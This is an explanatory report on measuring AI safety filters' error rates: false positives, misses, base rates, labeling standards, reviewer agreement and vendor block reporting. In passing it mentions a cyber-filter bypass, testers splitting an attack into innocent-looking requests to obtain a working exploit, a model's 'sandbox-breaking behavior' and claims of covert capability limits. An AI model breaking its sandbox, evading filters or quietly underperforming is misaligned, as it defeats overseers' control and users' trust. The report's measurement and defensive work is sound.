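# Measuring the error rates of AI safety filters: what vendors can disclose to the businesses that use their models

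## How AI safety filters work and how their errors are counted

An AI safety filter is a classifier program, separate from the main AI model, that sorts requests or answers into roughly "dangerous" and "fine" and can stop those it labels dangerous. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run filters alongside their large language models to prevent a few kinds of severe misuse, especially help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. In this report, the vendor is the company that runs the model and its filter, and the deployer is the business that builds a product or workflow on the model, such as a hospital software firm or a security consultancy.

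Filters make two kinds of error. A wrong block, or false positive, stops a request that the vendor's rules allow, and a miss, or false negative, lets through something the rules forbid. Wrong blocks harm the deployer and its customers, while misses mostly harm third parties.

Wrong blocks became a prominent complaint in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. At the launch, Anthropic said that requests on some topics would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests". It is hard to say how often this happens because "the error rate" can refer to several numbers, which can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same filter.

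### The path of a request

Suppose a deployer's IT helpdesk tool sends the model a customer's question and a log file. The filter checks both, so a line in the log that nobody typed can trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks for two related models, Opus 5 and 5.5, cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.

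The basic design dates from early 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system with one classifier that checks the model's input and another that checks its output. The output classifier gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score goes too high, the system stops the answer. The researchers trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content.

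Anthropic's researchers have since merged the two checks. The filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) judges the answer in the context of the request, and works in two stages to save money. A linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model produces anyway, runs on every exchange at almost no cost. When the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers ran the system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so roughly one escalated exchange in a hundred would have been blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes the same two-stage arrangement for its cybersecurity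 filter.

A filter can block a request before the model has produced anything or partway through an answer, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The deployer then receives a refusal or, if it has set up a fallback, an answer from another, usually less capable model. Both count as blocks because the filter has stopped the model that the deployer asked for. For users it suspects, OpenAI can also hold back the start of the answer while it runs extra checks, and if the request fails them, the user sees no text, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

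OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor use over longer periods. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. For its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The error rates below are per request and exclude mistakes made in this longer-term monitoring, such as wrongly suspending a customer.

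### Blocks, refusals and who sets the rules

The main model can also decline a request because its developers trained it to, which is different from a filter blocking the exchange. A filter either passes an exchange or stops it, whereas a trained model can also answer in part. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", which answer a risky question as far as is safe, perhaps in general terms, and leave out the dangerous detail.

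A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look much alike from outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) note in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic's interface gives both the same "refusal" status, and that a separate category label shows which classifier was responsible. Anyone who counts refusals without that label is measuring the model and the filter together. Research results can also combine the two. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. With filters, the model refused more than 95% of them, but it already refused 14% without filters, so the filters added about 81 percentage points.

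Some interventions may carry no label, and a deployer cannot count interventions that the vendor does not report. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on what Fable 5 would do, after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

Fable's filters are also vendor-imposed, meaning that only the vendor can change their rules and strictness. For example, Anthropic decides how wide to make the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Cloud providers sell configurable filters, which let the deployer choose the categories and how strict each should be. A deployer can also run the entire filter itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one with open weights, which anyone can download. Its constitution lists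 the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security analysis.

A deployer can measure a filter's errors far more easily if it runs the filter itself. It can label a few thousand requests, run them through the filter, and see how the results change at each level of strictness. If the vendor imposes the filter, the deployer can test only the live service, which returns decisions at one fixed setting. Testing for misses is even harder, because the deployer would have to send forbidden requests on purpose, and organisations get suspended for doing that.

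### Scores and thresholds

A filter produces a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the system blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Harmless requests mostly score low and harmful ones mostly score high, but the two groups overlap. A security engineer checking whether a patch works may write nearly the same words as an attacker. No threshold separates the groups completely, so the vendor has to choose which kind of error it prefers. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

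Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping wrong blocks under fixed caps. One cap required the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, to be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's.

Changing the threshold alone cannot reduce both false positives and missed attacks, but a better classifier can, because it shrinks the overlap. An early prototype by the same team, which prioritized resistance to attack, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training data more and recalibrated the thresholds. The new version, which covered the same subject matter, had a false positive rate of about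 1.74% and let fewer attacks through in their automated tests.

Vendors' announcements do not always make clear whether a filter has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or has just become stricter or more lenient. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging, so at least part of the gain came at the expense of more false alarms. In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution of its biology filter and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks and says the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. That is encouraging,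 but without a figure for misses before and after, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient boundary.

### The four outcomes and the rates

Every decision has one of four outcomes. The filter can block a forbidden request (a correct block) or pass it (a miss), and it can block an allowed request (a wrong block) or pass it (a correct pass). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

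- **False positive rate:** wrong blocks divided by all allowed requests.
- **False negative rate:** misses divided by all forbidden requests. Researchers often report its complement, recall, which is the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches.
- **Precision:** correct blocks divided by all blocks.
- **Base rate:** forbidden requests divided by all requests. This describes the traffic, and the filter has no influence on it.

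A written standard needs to define which requests are "forbidden" and which are "allowed". For simplicity, this first example treats every harmful request as forbidden and every harmless one as allowed. A filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
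| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%, but only 950 of its 10,940 blocks are correct, a precision of 8.7%. The other blocks, more than nine in ten, affect people who did nothing wrong.

These results are consistent because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small fraction of the harmless requests still far outnumbers nearly all of the harmful ones. If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter with the same two error rates would make 95,000 correct blocks and 9,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 91%.

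A vendor can therefore be right that its filter stops 1 harmless request in 100, and a deployer with only honest customers can also be right that every block it has seen from that filter was wrong. At a base rate of zero, every block is a mistake, so the deployer's experience is not by itself evidence that the filter is badly made.

The same arithmetic can show how many more harmless requests a stricter filter would block. Suppose a lower threshold raised the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The filter would catch 40 more harmful requests and wrongly block 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if the 40 requests are steps towards a biological weapon, but probably isn't for routine malware questions.

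### Why a block rate is not an error rate

The easiest figure to publish is the block rate, the share of all requests that the filter blocks. In the example it is 1.09%. Its relation to the error rates is

block rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

That is one known quantity and three unknown ones. A much worse filter, which caught only 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocked 10,440 harmless ones, would also make 10,940 blocks. A much better filter could make the same number on more dangerous traffic. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, it could catch 9,500 and wrongly block only 1,440 harmless ones. The block rate is 1.09% in all three cases, but the false negative rate is 5% in the first case, 50% for the worse filter and 5% for the better one, and precision is 8.7%, 4.6% and 87%, respectively.

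The block rate limits how common wrong blocks can be, since every wrong block counts towards it. When forbidden requests are rare, the false positive rate can be only slightly higher than the block rate. The 0.05% block rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured therefore means that the filter wrongly blocked few permitted requests, averaged over all traffic. It puts no useful limit on misses, because a filter that was switched off would have a block rate of zero and miss every forbidden request.

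People do confuse the trigger rate with the false-positive rate. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. Within days, Varin Khera, a security executive at SECStrike.ai, cited "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", as quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*. Khera added that legitimate security prompts triggered the filter significantly more often than that in SECStrike.ai's own tests. Both can be true, because the rate for a security firm can be much higher than the average over everyone's sessions. Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern with their chemical-weapons filter, which added few false positives on general traffic but noticeably more on chemistry questions.

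### Who needs the figures

A deployer needs the false positive rate on traffic like its own to choose a model and to plan for the requests that a weaker model will answer. It also has some interest in misses if its customers might misuse the product. The vendor needs both error rates to set its thresholds. An auditor needs the counts behind the rates and the vendor's standard for labeling requests, because it cannot check a percentage without the denominator. Regulators have to judge whether a safeguard does what its vendor claims, and they care most about misses. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes that apply to it.

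The vendor is by far the best placed to produce these numbers because it holds the scores, the thresholds and the traffic of all its customers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them the filter blocked. It also measured recall on a set of harmful examples. These results describe Anthropic's samples, so a deployer with a different mix of requests cannot assume they apply to its own traffic.

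The deployer sees which of its requests the filter blocked, if the vendor reports every block. It does not see the scores, so it cannot tell which decisions were close, and its logs do not distinguish harmful requests that passed from other answered requests. The documentation provides little of this missing information. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", but its developer guide gives no rate for any category.

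## Deciding which blocks and passes are errors

The worked example above treated every harmless request as allowed, but vendors' rules can forbid harmless requests. Fable 5's filter, for example, blocks penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with the client's permission to find weak points. Anthropic blocks this work on purpose, although it knows that much of it is legitimate. Blocking a legitimate test is an error if the standard is whether the request is harmful, but not if the standard is whether the vendor's rules forbid it. The same set of decisions can have a false positive rate of 2% or 24%, depending on which standard is used.

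### Three possible standards

Deciding whether a block or pass is an error starts with the vendor's written policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorization, but permits security testing on systems they own or have permission to test. It also states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so Anthropic accepts that its filter stops some work its policy allows.

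A narrower standard counts a decision as an error only if the filter failed to do what the vendor tuned it to do. The filter's target is the set of requests the vendor intends it to block. This target can be much wider than what the policy forbids, partly because a filter cannot check whether a client really signed a contract. Anthropic uses this standard for its own figures in the system card for Fable 5.1, which defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a blocked penetration test is not a false positive.

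Deployers also have their own views of what counts as legitimate work. A security consultancy will probably accept anything its clients have authorized. A bank might not want its customer helpdesk to give any hacking advice, and would count an answer about exploits as a miss even if the vendor's policy allowed it.

### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

Outsiders can only apply the filter's target if the vendor describes it in detail. For Fable 5, Anthropic has published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

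- Prohibited use includes ransomware, other malware, stealing data and getting past antivirus software. The filter should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not easily find. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic intends to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
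- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but still blocks "a large fraction".
- Benign use includes debugging, log analysis, installing patches and taking malware apart to see how it works. The filter is not meant to block any of it.

Blocks in the last two categories come largely from the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic counts a benign request that falls in the margin as a false positive, even though the margin is deliberate. This seems right, because if the standard were "whatever the filter is set to block", every block would be correct by definition, and a vendor could lower its false positive rate to zero by declaring a wider margin. Reviewers also need a standard they can apply without knowing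 the filter's score.

Blocks in the low-risk category remain hard to classify. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but also blocks a large fraction on purpose, so its list is not enough to determine whether a particular block is an error. Anyone measuring the error rate has to decide which of these blocks to count as errors and report that decision.

Here is how four harmless requests from a security consultancy fare under each standard:

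| Request | Written policy | Filter's target (Fable 5) | Consultancy's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a server log for signs of a break-in | Allowed | Benign: allow | Legitimate |
| Check the firm's own code for vulnerabilities that ordinary scanners find | Allowed | Low-risk dual use: unsettled | Legitimate |
| Break into a client's server under a signed contract | Allowed | High-risk dual use: block | Legitimate |
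| Disguise a test file to see whether the firm's own antivirus software catches it | Allowed | Prohibited: block | Legitimate |

Blocking the log search is an error by any standard. Whether the other three cases are errors depends on the standard used. Letting the penetration test through would be a miss relative to the filter's target, even though it harms nobody and the policy allows the work.

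The policy can also be stricter than the target. Bypassing another website's captcha probably breaks Anthropic's rule against circumventing other platforms' guardrails, but Anthropic lists captcha solving as outside the scope of its cybersecurity filter. Allowing an answer to such a request would count as a miss under the policy but a correct pass under the target.

Suppose the consultancy sends 1,000 authorized requests, of which 700 are benign, 100 are low-risk and 200 are high-risk. The filter blocks 14 of the benign requests, 40 of the low-risk ones and 190 of the high-risk ones.

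| Standard | Wrong blocks | Allowed requests | False positive rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy, or the consultancy's view | 244 | 1,000 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Filter's target, counting low-risk requests as allowed | 54 | 800 | 6.8% | 10 of 200 |
| Filter's target, counting low-risk requests as forbidden | 14 | 700 | 2.0% | 70 of 300 |

All three rates are correct. The consultancy needs the first to decide whether the model is useful to it. The vendor needs one of the other two to judge its classifier, because even a perfect classifier would block the 200 high-risk requests unless the vendor changed what it chooses to block.

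### When the standard changes

Vendors change what they block, which makes error rates hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives than with the previous safeguards. Anthropic attributes part of this to a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers the technique more typical of attackers. The figure therefore combines the effects of a better classifier and a rule that blocks less, and customers cannot tell how much each contributed. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in "interventions" per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and interventions would include correct blocks.

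The figures for Fable 5.2, which followed in November, are easier to interpret because counting blocks doesn't require deciding which were errors. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that the filter still stops penetration testing. To measure errors across versions, a vendor should run both filters on the same sample of requests and label each request under both the old rule and the new one.

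The standard can also differ between customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives vetted customers looser safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, in three tiers. One tier, Red Team Access, covers authorized penetration testing. Another, Defense Access, covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Blocking the same penetration test is therefore correct for a customer with Defense Access and an error for a customer with Red Team Access. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block allowed work in these tiers. A label that marks a block or pass as correct or wrong is only meaningful alongside the model, the customer's tier and the date.

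Finally, the standard has to specify whether it applies to single requests or whole tasks. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. According to Anthropic, one involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which the policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions still led to a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. An auditor would count no misses when judging each request alone, but four when judging by the result. Anthropic has a reasonable case for the first count, since the weaker model supplied the critical steps, but an auditor could also defend the second.

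### Labeling requests

People reviewing a sample of blocked and passed requests have to decide which ones the standard allows. They should write the rule down before they start, with examples of borderline cases, because experts do not automatically agree on such judgments. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored AI models' analyses of web attacks. Their initial agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.41 depending on the pair. After they calibrated their scoring, kappa was 0.93 to 0.97.

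Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce. The correction matters a lot when harmful requests are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of requests at random will agree on about 98% of them, with an expected kappa of zero. Reports should give kappa as well as the percentage agreement.

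Reviewers should not know what the filter decided, since they may defer to it or, if it annoys them, do the opposite. A blocked request often has no answer attached, which can reveal the decision. One solution is to mix blocked and passed requests and have reviewers label each one after seeing only the conversation up to the point of decision. Reviewers can then read the answers to the passed requests, in case an innocent-looking question produced a forbidden answer.

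Two people should label each request independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The agreement figure should be based on the first two people's original labels, because agreement is always perfect once every disagreement is settled. For one yes-or-no label in the web attack study, the initial kappa was 0.40 in one batch and 0.61 in another, and it rose to 1.00 after adjudication.

Reviewers also need the filter's full input, including files, search results and earlier turns. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code could reject a simple follow-up message because of something earlier in the conversation. A reviewer who reads only the last message would call that block an error, and might be mistaken. Microsoft similarly advises users of its configurable filter to check the context of the flagged content, then compare the content with the category definitions, before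 deciding that the filter made an error.

Decisions are harder to label when they depend on facts missing from the filter's input. The consultancy knows that its client signed a contract, but the conversation may not show this. It would be unfair to call the classifier inaccurate when it lacked that information, but the consultancy still doesn't get its answer. Reviewers can record two labels, one based on the filter's input and one based on all the known facts.

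Reviewers will be unable to decide some requests, and forcing a verdict on them hides the uncertainty. Suppose reviewers examine 200 blocks and find 150 wrong, 30 correct and 20 undecidable. The share of wrong blocks is then between 75% and 85%, depending on how many of the 20 were wrong. Dropping those 20 would give a single figure of 83%, which looks more precise than it is.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

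When misses are rare, even careful reviewers can report more false misses than real ones. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the 999 harmless requests, they will report about ten false misses. Including the real one, they will count about 11 misses, which is 11 times the true number.

There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of harmful requests that they flag) and specificity (the share of harmless requests that they leave alone). The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that flagged requests are a mixture of real catches and false alarms:

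flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If reviewers with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flag 11 of the 1,000 requests, about ten of those flags are likely to be mistakes. The corrected estimate is (0.011 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0011, or about one harmful request in 1,000.

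The answer is very uncertain. If the reviewers had flagged 8 requests instead of 11, the formula would have given a negative number. If their specificity were really 99.5%, the 11 flags would imply nearly seven harmful requests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for both chance in the sample and uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates. It relies on a calibration set, a group of requests with trusted labels on which to measure the reviewers' mistakes. With 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful calibration requests, a simple version of the interval, without the small-sample adjustments, runs from zero to about 11 harmful requests per 1,000. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 harmless calibration requests.

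Having an expert review the 11 flagged requests again takes much less work and removes most of the false misses, but it does not find harmful requests that the first reviewers overlooked.

The correction works better on blocks, where harmful requests are more common. If the same reviewers judged 300 of 1,000 blocks to be correct, the corrected figure would be about 326, give or take 36. However, each group needs its own calibration set, because blocked requests tend to be more borderline than passed ones and reviewers probably make more mistakes on them.

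### AI models as labelers

Humans cannot read enough traffic to find rare errors, so vendors also use AI models as reviewers. Anthropic used an AI grader in its tests of Fable 5.1's filter, but its description of the tests gives no figure for how well the grader agrees with human experts. Readers therefore cannot correct the results for the grader's mistakes.

AI labelers can be very accurate when the question is narrow. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security PhD students checked whether 50 reported findings matched known vulnerabilities, without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. The students agreed with each other every time, and the judge agreed with them on 48. The researchers also rechecked every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one that was wrong. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert graded AI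 agents' responses to computer break-ins using the same scoring guide as three AI judges. Agreement between the expert and the judges was 0.94 (weighted kappa).

Whether something is harmful is a less well-defined question, and the results are worse. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI model with two experts on whether a chatbot counselor's replies were harmful. The model and the experts agreed on 78% to 87% of cases, but the kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, even after the researchers excluded cases on which an expert was neutral. In *FUSE* (2026), which is closer to the subject of Anthropic's biology filter, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 harm responses. An AI judge ranked the responses in roughly the same order but scored them about 18 points higher on average. Such a judge could help to compare two filters, but its count of harmful responses would depend heavily on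 the cutoff. The experts' verdicts had a kappa of about 0.7, which limits how closely any labeler could match them.

Using several models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used the majority verdict of three fairly small open models on about 280,000 responses, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them. Larger models may agree more, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that a judge that agreed with the others on one criterion could be an outlier on another. Models can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a bias. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) recommends labelers from different vendors for this reason. That seems especially important here, since a vendor's own model may make the same mistakes as the filter it is grading.

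The Rogan–Gladen correction also applies to AI labelers, but it cannot make estimates from a weak labeler reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that calibration errors affect the corrected estimate more as sensitivity + specificity − 1 shrinks. For a labeler with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, that quantity is 0.6, so overestimating specificity by one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 1.7 points. If the true rate of harmful requests among passes is 0.1%, the shift is about 17 times that rate.

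## Recording what vendors report about each blocked request

Reviewers can label a request only if someone has saved it along with a record of what the filter did. Usually the deployer has to save both. The vendor's service reports a block once, in a few fields attached to the response, and a deployer that discards those fields may be unable to recover them.

Vendor-imposed filters report little more than a broad reason for a block, while configurable filters also report how suspicious the content looked. This is what the vendors' documentation described in late 2026:

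| Filter | Type | How a block appears | Reason given | Degree of suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters on Claude | Vendor-imposed | A "successful" response marked as a refusal, or an answer from another model | One of five categories, or none | Not reported |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Vendor-imposed | An error, sometimes partway through an answer | A general cybersecurity code | Not reported |
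| OpenAI's biology checks | Vendor-imposed | A delay and then no answer, or an error on everything a user sends | A notice that the user is blocked | Not reported |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Configurable | A response marked "intervened" | Category, topic or matching word | Confidence label |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Configurable | Depends on the deployer's settings | Harm category | Severity level |

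### Anthropic's refusals and fallbacks

When a web service fails, it normally returns an error code, and monitoring software counts those codes. But when Anthropic's filters block a request, the response has status 200, the standard code for success, and the only sign of the block is a `stop_reason` field with the value "refusal". Anthropic warns that a dashboard that counts errors will not include these blocks.

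The response also contains a category and a one-sentence explanation. There are five categories:

- `cyber` covers help with cyberattacks.
- `bio` covers help with biological harm.
- `frontier_llm` covers help with developing competing AI models.
- `reasoning_extraction` covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning.
- `general_harms` covers other parts of the usage policy.

Anthropic changes the wording of the explanations, so software should store the text but not depend on it. Both fields can also be null (empty) when a refusal fits none of the named categories. Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent. A deployer should count null refusals separately and not assume that a filter caused them.

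These categories are too broad to show whether a block was an error. The `cyber` category covers both ransomware, which Anthropic intends to block, and log analysis, which it intends to allow, so reviewers still have to read the request.

The categories have also changed over time. In 2025, Anthropic returned the refusal status without a category. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), it documented `cyber`, `bio` and null on May 28, added `reasoning_extraction` on June 9, and added the other two later. A chart of refusals by category would therefore show new kinds of block appearing during 2026 even if the deployer's traffic had stayed the same.

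Fallbacks are harder to spot than refusals because the response ends normally, with an answer. The `model` field shows which model wrote the answer. A "fallback" block in the content lists the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal. The most complete evidence is in `usage.iterations`, which lists every attempt and the tokens it used.

This list can also show when the filter acted. If the filter stops an answer partway through and the deployer isn't streaming (receiving the text as the model writes it), the service drops the partial answer. The response then looks the same as a block made before any output, and only the declined attempt's token count distinguishes the two. With streaming, the opening message may name the requested model before the filter acts, so software that records the model at that point will credit the answer to the wrong model.

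Later turns of the same conversation are a bigger problem for measurement. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends later turns straight to the model that took over. The requested model never receives those turns, so it never declines them and they contain no fallback block. A deployer can still recognize them, because the list of attempts has an entry for the fallback model but none for the requested one. Bricken and colleagues call this list the reliable way to tell which model served a turn.

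All this applies when Anthropic's service performs the fallback, which it can do on Anthropic's API and on a version of Google Cloud's offering that Anthropic manages. Elsewhere, the deployer's software has to resend the request. The refusal and the second answer then arrive as separate responses, and the deployer has to link them.

### OpenAI's errors, delays and account-level checks

When OpenAI blocks a request on cybersecurity grounds, it returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, this code can mean that OpenAI has temporarily revoked a customer's access because suspicious activity crossed a threshold. Every request to the affected models then fails, regardless of its content. For customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI does not store, the code can also mean that a classifier flagged a single request.

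Mistaking an account suspension for a series of separately blocked requests can badly distort an estimate of the filter's error rate. Suppose a helpdesk tool sends 500 requests a day and loses access for seven days. If it keeps trying, it will log 3,500 errors from one decision, and perhaps none of those requests had anything to do with hacking. To check for a suspension, the business can send a fixed, plainly harmless request under the same account and user. If that also fails with `cyber_policy`, the problem is probably the account. The business should then log one suspension with a start and an end, and leave the affected requests out of the filter's error rate.

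OpenAI's delayed answers leave even less evidence. The deployer sees only a longer wait while an extra check runs, and OpenAI documents no field that marks the delay. A deployer can record the time until the first text arrives, but a busy server also causes delays. These records are therefore more useful for finding patterns, such as one customer whose answers are consistently slow, than for deciding whether a check delayed a particular answer.

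These checks can also apply to requests unrelated to the original suspicion. When it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that an account with many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could temporarily face extra checks on every request to two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The checks would apply across products, so work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could slow down a conversation in ChatGPT. OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer contains this warning. It is unclear whether OpenAI ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

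In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher complained that the newer Astra model paused for extra thought on every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests. An account-level check or a filter that reacts to the biology in each message could explain this equally well. The researcher could have helped distinguish the two by asking for something unrelated to biology, such as a cake recipe, from the same account and checking whether the model still paused.

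With account-level checks, a block can depend on the account's earlier activity as well as on the request. If the same request gets an answer from a new account, that doesn't prove that the original block was random or that OpenAI has since fixed the filter. Because of these checks, one of a deployer's customers can also cause delays for the others.

OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a code for each end user, such as a scrambled internal user number, that the deployer attaches to requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says this lets OpenAI trace misuse to one person and makes disruption for the whole organization less likely. When OpenAI finds what it considers a high-confidence violation, it returns an "identifier blocked" error on all of that user's later GPT-5 requests. It says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

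Anthropic introduced a similar system in October 2026. *User Profiles* describes a header (a label sent with each request) that identifies the end customer. A deployer can also look up whether Anthropic has restricted or banned that customer, rather than having to infer it from a run of failures. Identifiers also help with the deployer's own analysis. Three hundred blocks spread over 300 customers suggest that the filter is too strict, whereas 300 blocks from one customer may be a correct response to an attack or the result of one person's unusual but legitimate job.

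OpenAI has also switched models after a safety check. In February 2026, *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) added a notice to Codex for requests that a cybersecurity check had rerouted to GPT-5.2. The software compares the model named in the response with the one requested. Deployers should do the same with every vendor, since the comparison takes almost no effort and doesn't require a special field for fallbacks.

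### Configurable filters and detect mode

Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides far more detailed reports through Guardrails, the configurable filters in Bedrock, its service that sells access to many companies' models. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, each response shows whether the guardrail intervened. If the deployer turns on a record called a trace, it also receives the harm category, the filter's confidence, the strictness setting and any matching word or phrase, with separate entries for the prompt and the answer.

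The confidence label shows which blocks were close calls. The deployer also knows which settings produced a decision, because AWS saves each finished version of a guardrail and the request specifies which version to use. Some interventions only hide part of the text, such as a phone number, and pass on the rest instead of blocking it all. The trace also gives the number of characters that the guardrail checked out of the total. If the guardrail checked only part of a document and found nothing, that result applies only to the part it checked.

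Guardrails also have a detect mode, which reports what the filter found without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a violence filter set to "high" strength, which blocks content even when the filter has low confidence. In detect mode, the trace shows that the filter detected violence with low confidence and took no action. The deployer can then lower the strength to "medium" or "low" and test again.

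Detect mode gives a deployer about the best data it could hope for. The model answers every request, so reviewers can see what a block would have prevented, and false alarms don't block customers during the test. But the filter doesn't protect customers either, so a cautious deployer would first try detect mode on saved requests or an internal version of the product. Reviewers still have to read some requests that the filter did not flag, because detect mode can't show what the filter missed.

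*Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* describes how CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, counts interventions by policy type. A deployer can use these totals to notice a sudden change, such as a doubling after a new release, but not to tell whether the extra interventions were mistakes, so it should save the individual traces too.

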